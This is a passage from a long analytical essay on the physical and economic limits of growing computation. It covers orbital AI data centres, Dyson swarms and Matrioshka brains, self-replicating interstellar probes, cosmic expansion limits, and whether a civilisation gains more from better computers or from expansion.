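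Speed is a better argument for orbit. In its reply to critics, SpaceX says it could add computing capacity faster in orbit than anyone can on the ground, where builders wait for land and grid connections. If a $35,000 chip stays useful for five years but sits idle for one of them because it has no power, its owner loses about $7,000, over twice what its electricity would cost. A company could sensibly pay more for orbit if it could start computing a year earlier.

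### Rockets and data links

This argument works only if rockets are available. SpaceX's prospectus says that adding 100 gigawatts a year, the company's goal, will take thousands of launches a year. By Canales's count, regulators have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year. Starship had reached orbit twice by the end of November 2026. If all 145 launches carried 100 tonnes of satellites weighing 10 kilograms per kilowatt, they would add 1.45 gigawatts a year. If the satellites lasted five years, the fleet would level off at about 7 gigawatts, an eighth of the power that data centres on the ground used in 2025.

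In the licence, the FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only below 600 kilometres, but the lowest orbits in SpaceX's table are at 686 kilometres. Canales concludes that the evidence supports a pilot fleet at most. This is a reasonable forecast for the next few years, but these obstacles are all matters of price, permission or factory output, and automated industry could change price and output quickly.

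Data links mainly limit which tasks orbital computers can do. A satellite that answers users' questions needs little contact with its neighbours, but training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, which is why Google wants its satellites close together. In the boundary orbits that SpaceX lists at around 725 kilometres, about 11,000 satellites would share each ring. They would be about four kilometres apart, a distance light crosses in 13 microseconds. Links to the ground are harder because clouds block lasers. 9to5Google lists high-bandwidth ground communications, heat and reliability as problems Google still has to solve.

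The constellation would be about 15,000 kilometres across. Sandberg's size limit for a mind that runs at human speed is 30,000 kilometres, so signal delay would not prevent the constellation from running a single mind at that speed.

### From Earth orbit to a Dyson swarm

Orbits around the Earth would eventually fill up. Satellites would need about 20 million square kilometres of panels to collect 6,000 terawatts, as much power as panels covering all the world's land would collect. That is about a sixth of the area of the Earth's disc, and many of the satellites would pass between the ground and the Sun. Larger collectors would have to orbit the Sun.

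In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a growing civilisation might eventually surround its star with enough structures to capture most of its light. A Dyson swarm would do this with many collectors, each in its own orbit, and could grow one satellite at a time. A rigid shell would not work because nothing would keep it centred on the star, a problem that separate orbits avoid.

Humanity has made almost no progress towards a Dyson swarm. In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, the astronomer Jason Wright (2023) estimates the total area of solar panels in Earth orbit at very roughly 0.1 square kilometres. A million AI1 satellites would have about 400 square kilometres of panels, and a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need 2.8 × 10¹⁷ square kilometres.

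Most of the material would have to come from somewhere with weaker gravity than the Earth. Lifting a kilogram out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules, compared with 9 million from Mercury and 2.8 million from the Moon. Real rockets use far more than the minimum. A Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane to put 100 tonnes into low orbit, so a satellite that weighs 10 kilograms per kilowatt has to run for about two months to generate as much energy as its launch fuel contained. On the Moon or Mercury, which have almost no air, an electric launcher could accelerate cargo along a track and straight into space. SpaceX's long-range plan, as Ivliev describes it, includes factories on the Moon that make solar panels and radiators, and a launcher that sends out 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year.

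Builders could make a swarm from Mercury in a loop:

1. Robots set up mines, factories and solar panels on the surface.
2. The factories make thin collectors, and electric launchers throw them into orbit around the Sun.
3. The collectors beam some of their power back to the surface.
4. The extra power runs more mines and factories, which make more collectors.

Energy would hardly slow this loop down. Sunlight at Mercury's distance is nearly seven times as strong as at the Earth's. A one-square-metre collector that weighs one kilogram and is 20 percent efficient would deliver 1,800 watts there, so it would take about 80 minutes to generate the energy needed to lift it. If making it took 100 million joules, a round number for illustration, it would generate the energy for both making and lifting it in 17 hours. As in the earlier estimates for industry on Earth, the time needed to build factories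 would limit growth more than energy would.

A complete swarm would need much less matter if it orbited closer to the Sun. At one kilogram per square metre, it would use up 85 percent of Mercury's mass at the Earth's distance, but only 13 percent at Mercury's own distance.

### Forty-four doublings to the Sun's output

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and humanity uses 1.8 × 10¹³, so

**doublings = log₂ (3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 44**

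About eight of these doublings could happen on Earth's land, and the other 36 would have to happen in space. If the collectors turned only 20 percent of sunlight into electricity, the useful total would be about 42 doublings.

An economy that doubled every year would need 44 years to go from today's power use to the Sun's whole output, and one that doubled every six months would need 22. At 3 percent a year, close to the recent growth rate of the world economy, it would take about 1,000 years. These times assume constant growth, which has no precedent over so many doublings. The last doubling would add half of all the collectors.

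One star offers much more room for growth than better chips do. By the earlier estimates, efficiency can double 11 to 15 more times before ordinary computers reach the Landauer limit at room temperature, while power can double 44 times within the solar system. Doing both would double a civilisation's computation 55 to 59 times.

### The Matrioshka brain

The computers in a swarm would give off heat at a lower temperature than the starlight they run on. In an influential paper from the 1990s, Robert Bradbury proposed reusing that heat. His Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls, is a set of computing shells around a star. The innermost shell runs on starlight. The next shell runs on the heat the first gives off, and so on outward, with each shell larger and colder than the last.

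A shell's temperature depends on its distance from the star. Writing R for the shell's radius and R★ and T★ for the star's radius and surface temperature,

**T = T★ × √(R★ / R)**

A shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun would be at about 394 kelvin. A colder shell around a hotter one could run heat engines on the hotter shell's waste heat. In the ideal case, the engines would turn a share 1 − T₂/T₁ of that heat into work, where T₁ is the hotter shell's temperature and T₂ the colder shell's. For shells at 1,000 and 300 kelvin, that share is 70 percent.

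### Why nesting adds little

Wright tested the idea with the thermodynamics of radiation. For computers at the Landauer limit, the fastest rate at which a single shell can erase bits is

**erasures per second = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T★)**

L is the star's output, and the last factor is the largest share of starlight that the shell can turn into work. The factor of 4/3 appears because thermal radiation carries away a third more entropy than its energy divided by its temperature. Wright simplified the calculations by assuming one-way optical devices that keep any heat from flowing back towards the star.

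Apart from constants, the rate is 1/T − 1/T★. For an inner shell at T₁ and an outer shell at T₂, the two rates add up to

**(1/T₁ − 1/T★) + (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) = 1/T₂ − 1/T★**

Together, the two shells do only as much computation as the outer shell could do alone, because the inner shell's temperature cancels out of the total. The inner shell uses the energy first, but it is hotter, so each erasure takes more energy. With shells at 1,000 and 300 kelvin around a star at 6,000 kelvin, the inner shell does 26 percent of the computation and the outer shell does 74 percent. Omitting the inner shell would therefore save material without reducing the total.

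Wright repeated the calculation for less efficient engines, using a standard formula for heat engines that run at maximum power, and found that inner shells then reduce the total. The loss is about 19 percent for the same two shells.

Bradbury's design does help computers that use much more energy than the Landauer limit, as all of today's do. Such a chip needs about the same energy per operation whether it is hot or cold, so reusing the energy yields more operations. Wright calculated that five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvin could together do work equal to 3.56 times the star's output. An infinite number of shells over the same range would reach about 5.4 times.

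The gain from adding colder shells is smaller than it sounds, because those shells are enormous. By the temperature formula, the 300-kelvin shell would be 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and the 10-kelvin shell about 1,500 times as far. The two innermost shells do work equal to 1.53 times the star's output. Adding the other three would multiply that by 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, but would take roughly 800,000 times as much material. Light would take 18 days to cross the outermost shell.

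### Small, hot swarms

Wright's analysis also shows where to put a limited amount of matter. A collector closer to the star catches much more light, but it also runs hotter, which raises the energy needed for each erasure. Moving a collector from the Earth's distance to a tenth of that distance would give it 100 times as much sunlight and raise its temperature from 394 to about 1,250 kelvin. Under the formula above, it would perform about 27 times as many erasures per second. For engines that do other kinds of work, the best place for a single satellite is about 1.6 stellar radii from the star's centre, where any known material would melt. In practice, a civilisation with little material would build as close to the star as its machines could survive.

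That limit is severe for existing electronics, since ordinary silicon chips fail far below 1,250 kelvin. Wright assumed that each satellite's radiator has the same area as its collector. A designer could instead give the satellite a larger radiator, or use lightweight mirrors to send concentrated sunlight to computers farther out. Either choice needs more matter per watt, which would reduce the advantage of building close to the Sun.

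Once a swarm captures most of the star's light, adding matter increases computation very little. The extra matter can only make the swarm larger and colder, and the computing rate grows as the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the rate takes 16 times the mass. If gathering matter took no effort, the largest and coldest structure would still be best. Wright's preference for small swarms follows from the assumption that gathering matter takes effort.

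With reversible computers, doubling the hardware running on the same starlight would increase computing by 41 percent, so a civilisation that used them would have more reason to bring in extra matter.

### Outward from the Earth, compact around the Sun

Building a Dyson swarm is outward growth by any definition, but the swarm would be small on the scale of the galaxy. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, it would be only about six light-minutes across, though minds running a million times faster than people would experience 12 years while a signal crossed it.

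Fast growth also favours a compact swarm. A cargo coasting from Mercury's orbit to the Earth's takes about 105 days on the route that needs the least energy. If every new generation of factories had to make that trip, the earlier formula for construction delays implies that doubling the swarm every three weeks would require factories 33 times as productive as they would need to be without it. Builders who stayed near Mercury would avoid most of the delay.

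People who expect inward growth and those who expect expansion could therefore both support this stage. A civilisation that cared mainly about dense, closely connected computing would still gain 44 doublings of power from it, and would need to dismantle at most one small planet.

The two groups would disagree about what to do next. At the Landauer limit, a civilisation with a complete swarm at the Earth's distance could double its computation by making the swarm four times as wide or by building a second one like it around another star. Widening the swarm would take 16 times the material, about three-quarters of the Earth's mass. The nearest stars as bright as the Sun are the pair Alpha Centauri A and B, 4.4 light-years away, which together give off about twice as much light as the Sun.

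## Sending self-replicating probes to other stars and galaxies

Once collectors capture most of the Sun's light, more power has to come from other stars. Shipping a whole industry to each of them would take an enormous fleet, so most proposals rely on self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find and send the copies on. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, points out that the senders then have to supply only the first generation. A civilisation with a Dyson swarm could easily power the launches. Getting the probes to stop at their destination and copy themselves reliably is much harder. Nearly all the computing power gained also stays where the probes land.

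### Launching probes at every reachable galaxy

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked whether humanity could send probes to every galaxy within its reach. They used exploratory engineering, which looks for designs that known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build, without predicting when. They assumed engineers will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task people can perform.

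The replicator is the part of the probe that lands and builds. Armstrong and Sandberg gave it a mass of 30 grams, including its computer and manipulator arms. They reasoned from natural examples such as the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram yet builds an oak from sunlight and local material. Instructions would add little mass, since a gram of DNA can hold about 9 × 10²⁰ bits. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, taken from a fusion-powered design that Robert Freitas published in 1980.

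Power for the launches would come from a Dyson swarm made from Mercury. Robots start with one square kilometre of solar panels. A third of the sunlight becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power lifts material into space. In five years, one square kilometre of collectors at Mercury's distance can lift about 5 million tonnes. Half of this is suitable for new collectors, enough to build about 670 square kilometres at the paper's four kilograms per square metre. Six rounds, or 30 years, would produce enough collectors to surround the Sun, which agrees with the 31 years that Armstrong and Sandberg calculated. The plan needs the collecting area to double about every six months, as fast as Binder's central estimate for the growth of a robot economy on Earth.

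The probes carry no fuel for the launch. Coilguns, which are long rows of electromagnets, push them up to speed along a track. At the destination there is no launcher to slow them down, so they need rockets:

**launch mass = delivered mass × e^(artanh(v/c) ÷ (u/c))**

Here v is the speed the probe has to lose, u is the rocket's exhaust speed, and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. At low speeds, artanh(v/c) is close to v/c. A fusion rocket's exhaust would leave at about 8.4 percent of light speed, so to stop from 80 percent of light speed, the probe needs a launch mass about 456,000 times the mass it delivers, or nearly 14 tonnes for a 30-gram replicator.

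| Braking method | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Target galaxies | Probes per galaxy | Sunlight needed, 30 g replicator | Sunlight needed, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
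| Cosmic expansion only | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The launch masses are for the 30-gram replicator. The last row is the least realistic, because the expansion of the universe would slow a probe enough only if it were travelling to the most distant galaxies.

The six hours in the title come from the fusion case. A probe's kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 80 percent of light speed, a 15-tonne probe has 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, and 1.5 billion of them have 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. A third of the sunlight becomes electricity and half of that becomes kinetic energy, so launching all the probes takes the Sun's whole output for six hours.

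This figure describes an amount of energy and would be absurd as a launch schedule, because it would require 70,000 launches a second. Even at 100,000 times the acceleration of Earth's gravity, each probe would need a track 60 million kilometres long, about the distance from Mercury to the Sun. Lasers could push the probes without a track, and spreading the launches over years or centuries would not change the conclusion.

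On arrival, each replicator would build a swarm around a local star and launch probes at the other stars in its galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that two or three generations would reach nearly every star.

### Which assumptions matter most

Some of the assumptions could be badly wrong without much effect. If the collectors were half as efficient, the launches would take twice as much sunlight. A 500-tonne replicator would raise the requirement to thousands of years of sunlight, which is still a short time compared with the flights.

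The rocket's exhaust speed matters far more because it appears in the exponent of the ratio of launch mass to delivered mass. Halving the assumed speed would square that ratio. Each fusion probe would then weigh about 6 million tonnes at launch, and the launches would take about 285 years instead of six hours. If the replicator also weighed 500 tonnes, they would take billions of years.

A magnetic sail, a superconducting loop whose magnetic field pushes against charged particles in space, might avoid this problem by slowing the craft without fuel. In *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), an interview by the AI risk research institute MIRI, Sandberg cites a calculation that such a sail could slow a probe from 99 percent of light speed to ordinary interplanetary speeds in about two centuries. The sail would work only near or inside the target galaxy, where there is enough gas to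 push against.

Dust is the other exponential risk. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive an impact of 800,000 joules, about the energy of a grenade. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram carries that much. The chance of meeting no such grain is

**chance of survival = e^(−area × distance × dangerous grains per unit volume)**

The probe folds up to expose only one square centimetre to the dust. Even so, only about one in 31 would survive the trip to the farthest galaxies. Launching 40 probes would give a 73 percent chance that at least one arrives, and launching about 140 would raise that to 99 percent. If dangerous grains were ten times as common, reaching each of the farthest galaxies would take about 7 × 10¹⁴ probes.

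Nearer galaxies would still be within range even if dust were ten times denser. Armstrong and Sandberg's formula implies that an unshielded probe would then fly about 390 million light-years on average before a fatal impact. However, they warn that such dust would make it hard to leave the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies that gravity binds to the Milky Way.

Dust can be a few million times denser inside galaxies, and Sandberg told MIRI that the same probe could expect to cover only about 3,000 light-years there. That is enough to leave the Milky Way's dusty disc but far too little to cross it, so fast probes within the Galaxy would need shields or a route above the disc. Nobody has measured how common the larger, more dangerous grains are.

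Interstellar gas is also a hazard. Sandberg (2018) calculates in *Space races* that at 87 percent of light speed, the gas would deliver 46,000 watts per square metre to the front of a probe, about 34 times the intensity of sunlight at Earth. A long, thin probe would heat up less because it has a small front and large sides that radiate heat.

The replicator, a 30-gram machine that must land on an asteroid and build an industry, is the least developed part of the design. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) quotes the engineer Alex Ellery, who concludes that self-replicating machines are feasible. His group has 3D-printed electric motors and identified a way to print simple computing circuits, but this is still far from a complete replicator.

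Exploratory engineering has succeeded before. Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. Epoch AI concedes that it chose only successful examples. Armstrong and Sandberg's study is good evidence that energy would not prevent expansion between galaxies, but weak evidence about how soon anyone could build the probes.

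### Ivliev's slow probes

Slower probes avoid most of these difficulties. Ivliev considers a 10-kilogram probe that travels at one hundredth of light speed:

**½ × 10 kg × (3 × 10⁶ metres per second)² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules**

A one-gigawatt power station produces that much energy in 12.5 hours, though the figure leaves out launch losses and braking. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probe needs nearly 7 billion times as much energy per kilogram delivered.

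Braking is also far easier. By the rocket formula, their fission rocket would need only 0.29 kilograms of fuel and engine per kilogram delivered to stop from 1 percent of light speed, compared with about a million kilograms from 50 percent. A reactor would hardly fit in a 10-kilogram probe, so Ivliev's version would have to be heavier or use a sail. Dust is less dangerous too. A probe that can survive a grenade could withstand a 0.18-milligram grain at 1 percent of light speed, about 120,000 times the mass it could withstand at 99 percent.

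The disadvantage of probes is that they are slow. A probe at 1 percent of light speed takes about 440 years to reach Alpha Centauri and 10 million years to cross the Galaxy. If probes moved in hops of 10 light-years and took 500 years to copy themselves at each stop, as Freitas's design would, the crossing would take 15 million years. Both crossing times are short compared with the Galaxy's age of about 10 billion years.

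Ivliev imagines a civilisation that launches one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough for every star system within 100 light-years. Each successful probe builds only two or three more, under controls that can stop the copying. Within a few million years there would be a million to a billion sites, which would use little power and be hard to see from a distance.

Ivliev suggests that a civilisation could do most of its computing in dense, efficient machines at home and use its probes as observatories and backup archives. It would then spread outward without adding much computing away from home, so the distance it has spread would be a poor measure of how much it computes. A million archives running on a kilowatt each would together use one gigawatt, less than a large group of data centres.

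### Copying without dangerous errors

A probe that copied itself wrongly might fail, or it might ignore its limits and consume everything it reached. In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that a prudent civilisation would never build self-replicating probes. Frank Tipler, whose argument they were answering, had proposed safeguards that would stop a faulty copy from working.

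Wiley defends Tipler by comparing probe replication with cell division. Visiting every star in the Galaxy would take about 10¹¹ copies, while a human body makes about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop cancer. This is only partly reassuring, because the immune system destroys many faulty cells, while a faulty probe might be light-years from anything able to stop it, and a single one could cause disaster.

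A self-replicating probe could detect damage to its stored instructions with a checksum, a short number computed from a file. The chance that random damage leaves a 256-bit checksum unchanged is about one in 10⁷⁷, so the probe should almost always detect accidental errors. But a checksum cannot reveal a mistake in the original design, and it is useless if the machinery that checks it has failed. Flights between galaxies would also last millions of years, far longer than anyone has tested a machine.

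Direct flights reduce the number of generations of copying. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a probe at its final star is two or three generations from the original. Crossing the Galaxy in hops of 10 light-years would take 10,000 generations, giving errors and changes of purpose many more chances to accumulate.

Some writers have suggested that mutated probes would prey on the others and halt the expansion. Wiley replies that predators would struggle to catch prey that moves outward at top speed and needs to stop only to copy itself. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, cites a 2019 analysis in which Duncan Forgan found that predators generally would not reduce the number of probes much.

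### The reachable universe

The expansion of space limits how far even a perfect probe can go. Gravity holds the Local Group together, but more distant galaxies are moving away, and the expansion is speeding up. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, measures distances on a map that shows every galaxy where it is today. On this map,

**distance light can still cover = c × ∫ dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future**

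The scale factor a(t) is the size of the universe relative to today. As it grows, light covers less distance each year, measured at today's scale. In the far future, the scale factor will double every 12 billion years. If it did so from now on, light leaving today could cover a total of 12 ÷ ln 2, or 17.3 billion light-years, at today's scale. Space is currently expanding slightly faster than that, so Ord's full calculation gives 16.5 billion.

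Ord calls the region within this distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 percent of those that astronomers can in principle observe now. A ship travelling at a constant fraction of light speed can reach the same fraction of the distance, so the number of galaxies it can reach is proportional to the cube of that fraction. At 10 percent of light speed, about 20 million are reachable. At Ivliev's 1 percent, the number would be 20,000 based on the average density of galaxies, but over such a short range the true number depends on how nearby galaxies are arranged.

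Expansion limits a coasting probe's range by gradually lowering its speed relative to the galaxies it passes. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probe, launched at half the speed of light, could reach only about 4 billion light-years. Sandberg reports that stopping every billion years to accelerate again would extend this distance by 86 percent, putting about six times as many galaxies within reach. At moderate speeds, then, a probe can get much further in a few long hops than in one direct flight, and the hops require few generations of copying.

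Going from the Sun's power output to that of all the Milky Way's stars would take about 35 doublings. Ord puts the power of the whole affectable universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, which is another 32 doublings. Growing from humanity's present power use to the Sun's output would take fewer doublings, 44, but most of the 67 beyond that would be far slower. Even at the speed of light, reaching half of the accessible galaxies would take 30 billion years.

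All these limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Ord notes that if the acceleration stopped, the boundary might not exist.

### How much a delay loses

The reachable distance shrinks by about one light-year per year. Volume shrinks three times as fast in proportion, so each year of delay loses

**3 ÷ 16.5 billion ≈ one part in 5.5 billion**

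About three galaxies a year move out of reach. Ord calculates that waiting a million years would lose 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies, waiting 100 million years would lose 2 percent, and waiting a billion years would lose about 20 percent. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group would still be reachable.

Stars also burn fuel during the delay. Ord considers this loss small for a sufficiently advanced civilisation, because stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light. Matter that spirals into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as energy.

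Cosmic expansion therefore gives a civilisation almost no reason to hurry. If it spent a million years making its computers denser and more efficient before launching anything, it would still have 99.98 percent of the galaxies to aim for. Better probes could easily make up for the rest. In *Space races*, Sandberg gives the condition under which a later, faster ship arrives first:

**distance × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > delay**

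For a trip to Alpha Centauri, doubling a probe's speed from 10 to 20 percent of light speed justifies delaying the launch by up to 22 years. For a galaxy a billion light-years away, a probe already travelling near light speed needs to become only about one part in a billion faster to justify a year's delay.

### Who receives the gains

A colony around another star could build as much computing power as its parent civilization has around the Sun, but the parent could bring little of it home. Launching a kilogram from another star at 1 percent of light speed takes about 500,000 times as much energy as lifting it from Mercury. The losses are even larger between galaxies. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) estimates that gathering distant matter into one place would use up 65 percent of the mass within range.

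A colony could send energy to its parent system by laser, but some of it would be lost at each end, and the parent system would need extra computers and radiators to use the rest. Building those computers at the colony and sending back the results would be simpler.

The parent therefore receives information from its colonies, but late. A thousand colonies, each with as much computing power as the Sun's swarm, add ten doublings to the civilisation's total but don't make the parent's own computers faster. They help the parent only with problems that split into independent parts and can wait at least nine years for an answer, the time a signal takes to travel to the nearest star and back. Scientific discoveries and better designs suit this arrangement well, because a short message can be very valuable.

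At greater distances, even information stops arriving. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the distance light can still cover as a budget. With v as a fraction of light speed, a journey over distance R uses R/v of the budget, and each later signal between the colony and its home galaxy uses another R. The farthest colony that can exchange n signals with home is therefore at

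**R = 16.5 billion light-years × v ÷ (1 + nv)**

The table applies this formula to Ord's 20 billion galaxies and assumes that the expansion keeps up a constant speed.

| Speed of expansion (share of light speed) | Galaxies reached | Can send a signal home | Can also receive a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 million | 15 million | 12 million |
| 50% | 2.5 billion | 740 million | 310 million |
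| 80% | 10 billion | 1.8 billion | 580 million |
| 99% | 19 billion | 2.5 billion | 730 million |

At expansion speeds above about 26 percent of light speed, most colonies in other galaxies can never send results home. Expanding faster still increases the number that can, but it adds even more that cannot. Olson concludes that colonies unable to report back are worthless to a parent that cares only about results at home. Their inhabitants would keep all the computing power and could found further colonies for their own benefit.

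Communication with galaxies just outside the Local Group would remain possible for far longer than with more distant ones. Some 2,770 signals could pass between the Milky Way and NGC 300, about 6 million light-years away, before cosmic expansion separates them. Each signal would take at least 6 million years to arrive. Within the Local Group, cosmic expansion does not limit the number of messages.

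## Whether it pays to improve computers, expand or wait

A colony keeps nearly all the computing power it builds, so a civilisation considering one has to compare it with other uses of the same resources. It could use its next tonne of material and joule of energy to build better computers or to gain more material and energy, or it could store them for later. Each choice is an investment that can be judged by how much it returns and how soon.

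### The case for better computers first

Some futurists who expect growth to turn inward argue that improving computers takes far fewer resources than settling other stars. Chipmakers have doubled the performance of their products every few years with a tiny part of the world's resources. A colony around another star might double a civilisation's computing power after hundreds or thousands of years, if the ship survived and nobody had taken the star first. The resources needed for the ship could produce many generations of better chips in the meantime. By this argument, interstellar travel is worthwhile only once computers stop improving. Each improvement also increases how much computing a civilisation gives up when it uses material and energy for a ship.

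The weakest part of this case is the fear that another civilisation will have already taken the star. If expansion requires so many resources that every civilisation stays at home, other stars should be unoccupied.

The rest is ordinary discounting. A mission has to match what the same resources would have become at home:

**required return = 2^(length of mission ÷ doubling time at home)**

If investments at home double every year, a ten-year mission must return about a thousand times (2¹⁰) what it used to match them. If they double once a century, it must return only about 7 percent more than it used. The table also includes two flights to Alpha Centauri, but leaves out the time needed to build anything there.

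| Doubling time at home | 10-year mission | 44-year flight (10% of light speed) | 440-year flight (1% of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,000 times | 2 × 10¹³ times | 3 × 10¹³² times |
| 15 years | 1.6 times | 8 times | 700 million times |
| 100 years | 1.07 times | 1.4 times | 21 times |
| 1,000 years | 1.007 times | 1.03 times | 1.4 times |

Slow growth at home therefore favours leaving, but the argument for staying gets stronger as growth speeds up. It is strongest during an intelligence explosion, when growth would be fastest.

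But a self-replicating probe can meet some very demanding targets, because it is tiny compared with a star. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probe has 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy at launch. Suppose it took 50 years in all to fly to Alpha Centauri and build a swarm there. If the swarm turned a third of the starlight into useful power, as they assume, it would deliver about 8 × 10³³ joules in its first year. That is nearly 10¹³ times the launch energy, or 43 doublings, so the mission would beat any investment at home that took more than about 14 months to double.

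Compound growth at home can beat a mission only while there is still room to grow. An investment that doubled every year would do better in theory, but after 50 years it would have grown to 10³⁶ joules, about 80 times the energy the Sun gives off in a year.

### When to leave

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out the choice formally. In his model, a colony can put its output into its own growth or into "seeds", the ships that found new colonies. Its growth slows as it uses up its best material. A seed launched later is worth less, because rivals take the free stars first. If the colony can grow at a rate g and a seed loses value at a rate γ, the best plan has two stages:

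1. While g is greater than γ, the colony puts everything into its own growth.
2. When g falls to γ, it spends almost everything on seeds.

If a year's delay lowers a seed's value by 2 percent, the colony should keep growing until its growth slows to 2 percent a year, and only then launch seeds. Launching even a few earlier would be a loss, because the capital they use would have grown faster than a seed loses value. A seed that lands among untouched asteroids multiplies about as fast as industry at home did when it had untouched asteroids to use, so while some remain at home, sending a seed elsewhere just delays growth by the length of the flight.

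Hanson concluded that colonists should not leave the solar system in earnest until growth there begins to slow. His model describes a wave of colonists who have long been spreading, so it applies only approximately to the first departure. It also holds technology fixed and assumes that colonists are indifferent to risk. Hanson wrote that a model of the first departure would need to allow for technological change and risk aversion. A cautious civilisation might launch a few seeds early as insurance, even if doing so lowered its expected growth.

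Under the rule, a civilisation with no rivals could wait a very long time. Its seeds would lose value only through cosmic expansion, at about one part in 5.5 billion a year, and almost any growth at home is faster than that.

### Why growth at home has to slow

Efficiency gains and the Sun's output are both finite. Ordinary chips have perhaps 11 to 15 doublings in efficiency left. *The future of growth* (Magnus Vinding, 2017) collects estimates of how soon exponential growth must end. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that no civilisation could keep up Moore's law for more than 600 years, even if it spread at the speed of light. Krauss later said that humanity could keep it up for less than 400 more years, partly because computing power has already been growing for over a century.

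Tom Murphy, also a physicist, made a similar calculation for energy. If energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, it increases tenfold every century. To meet that demand, solar panels would have to cover all the land in less than 350 years and the whole Earth in 400. Growth would require the Sun's entire output after 1,350 years and that of every star in the Galaxy after 2,500. No civilisation could cross the Galaxy in that time, so Vinding estimates that growth would end more than 500 years earlier. New energy sources would hardly help, since by Vinding's estimate, turning all the Galaxy's other ordinary matter into stars would prolong growth by only about 50 years.

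Hanson (2009) applied the same reasoning to the whole economy in *Limits to growth*. In the passage Vinding quotes, the world economy doubles about every 15 years. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ over 10,000 years. The Galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living. Even after 3,000 years, each atom would have to support the equivalent of one person at that standard.

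One objection is that economic value need not depend on atoms. Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009) describes a universe that contains one person and an excellent virtual reality machine, in which that person is a god. *Staving off cosmic Malthus* (2009) looks for more "room at the bottom" than Hanson's count of atoms allows. These objections may matter for living standards, but valuing an experience more highly does not provide more operations per second, and computation is still subject to physical limits such as Lloyd's.

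The researcher Caspar Oesterheld pointed out to Vinding that past forecasts of limits to growth have often failed. Vinding replied that those forecasts depended on doubtful estimates of food and raw materials, while the limits discussed here depend on well-tested physics. New physics could still change these limits, and engineering problems could stop growth long before it reached them.

Economic growth may already have peaked. Vinding notes that the world economy grew by about 6 percent a year in the mid-1960s and by about 3 percent recently. By Hanson's rule, that slowdown would not yet justify leaving, because 3 percent a year is still far above the rate at which a seed loses value if no rivals are near.

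A faster-growing economy reaches its limits sooner. Hanson has suggested that the economy could double every one or two weeks in its next era. At 15 days per doubling, 10,000 years of growth at today's rate would take 27 years. An intelligence explosion would therefore make leaving less worthwhile while rapid growth lasts, but it would also shorten that period.

### The ceiling on expansion

Outward growth slows as well. Ships that travel at speed v for a time t can reach a volume of (4/3)π(vt)³. This volume grows by 4πv³t² a year. Dividing the second expression by the first cancels the speed:

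**highest growth rate = 3 ÷ t**

The ceiling on growth from expansion is 3 percent a year after 100 years, 0.3 percent after 1,000 and 0.03 percent after 10,000. Faster ships would make the civilisation larger at every date but would not raise its percentage growth. Within the Galaxy, the ceiling eventually falls from 3/t to 2/t, where t is the number of years since expansion began. This is because most stars lie in a disc roughly 1,000 light-years thick, so once ships have gone much farther than that, the number of stars within reach grows only as the square of time.

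*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues that colonisation cannot stay exponential because every colonist takes up space. Econlib (2009) quotes Hanson on the limits to both inward and outward growth. He expects people eventually to learn everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms, while the speed of light limits how fast they can get more atoms.

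These limits suggest improving computers first and expanding later. Chips whose efficiency doubles every 2.7 years improve at a continuous rate of 26 percent a year. Expansion to other stars could match that rate only in its first 12 years, when even ships at light speed would have reached no more than a few dozen stars. While chips keep improving at roughly this pace, the advocates of inward growth are right that better computers add more computing than expansion does. But at that pace ordinary chips would reach their limit within 30 to 40 years, while expansion, though much slower, could continue for billions of years.

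### Doing both

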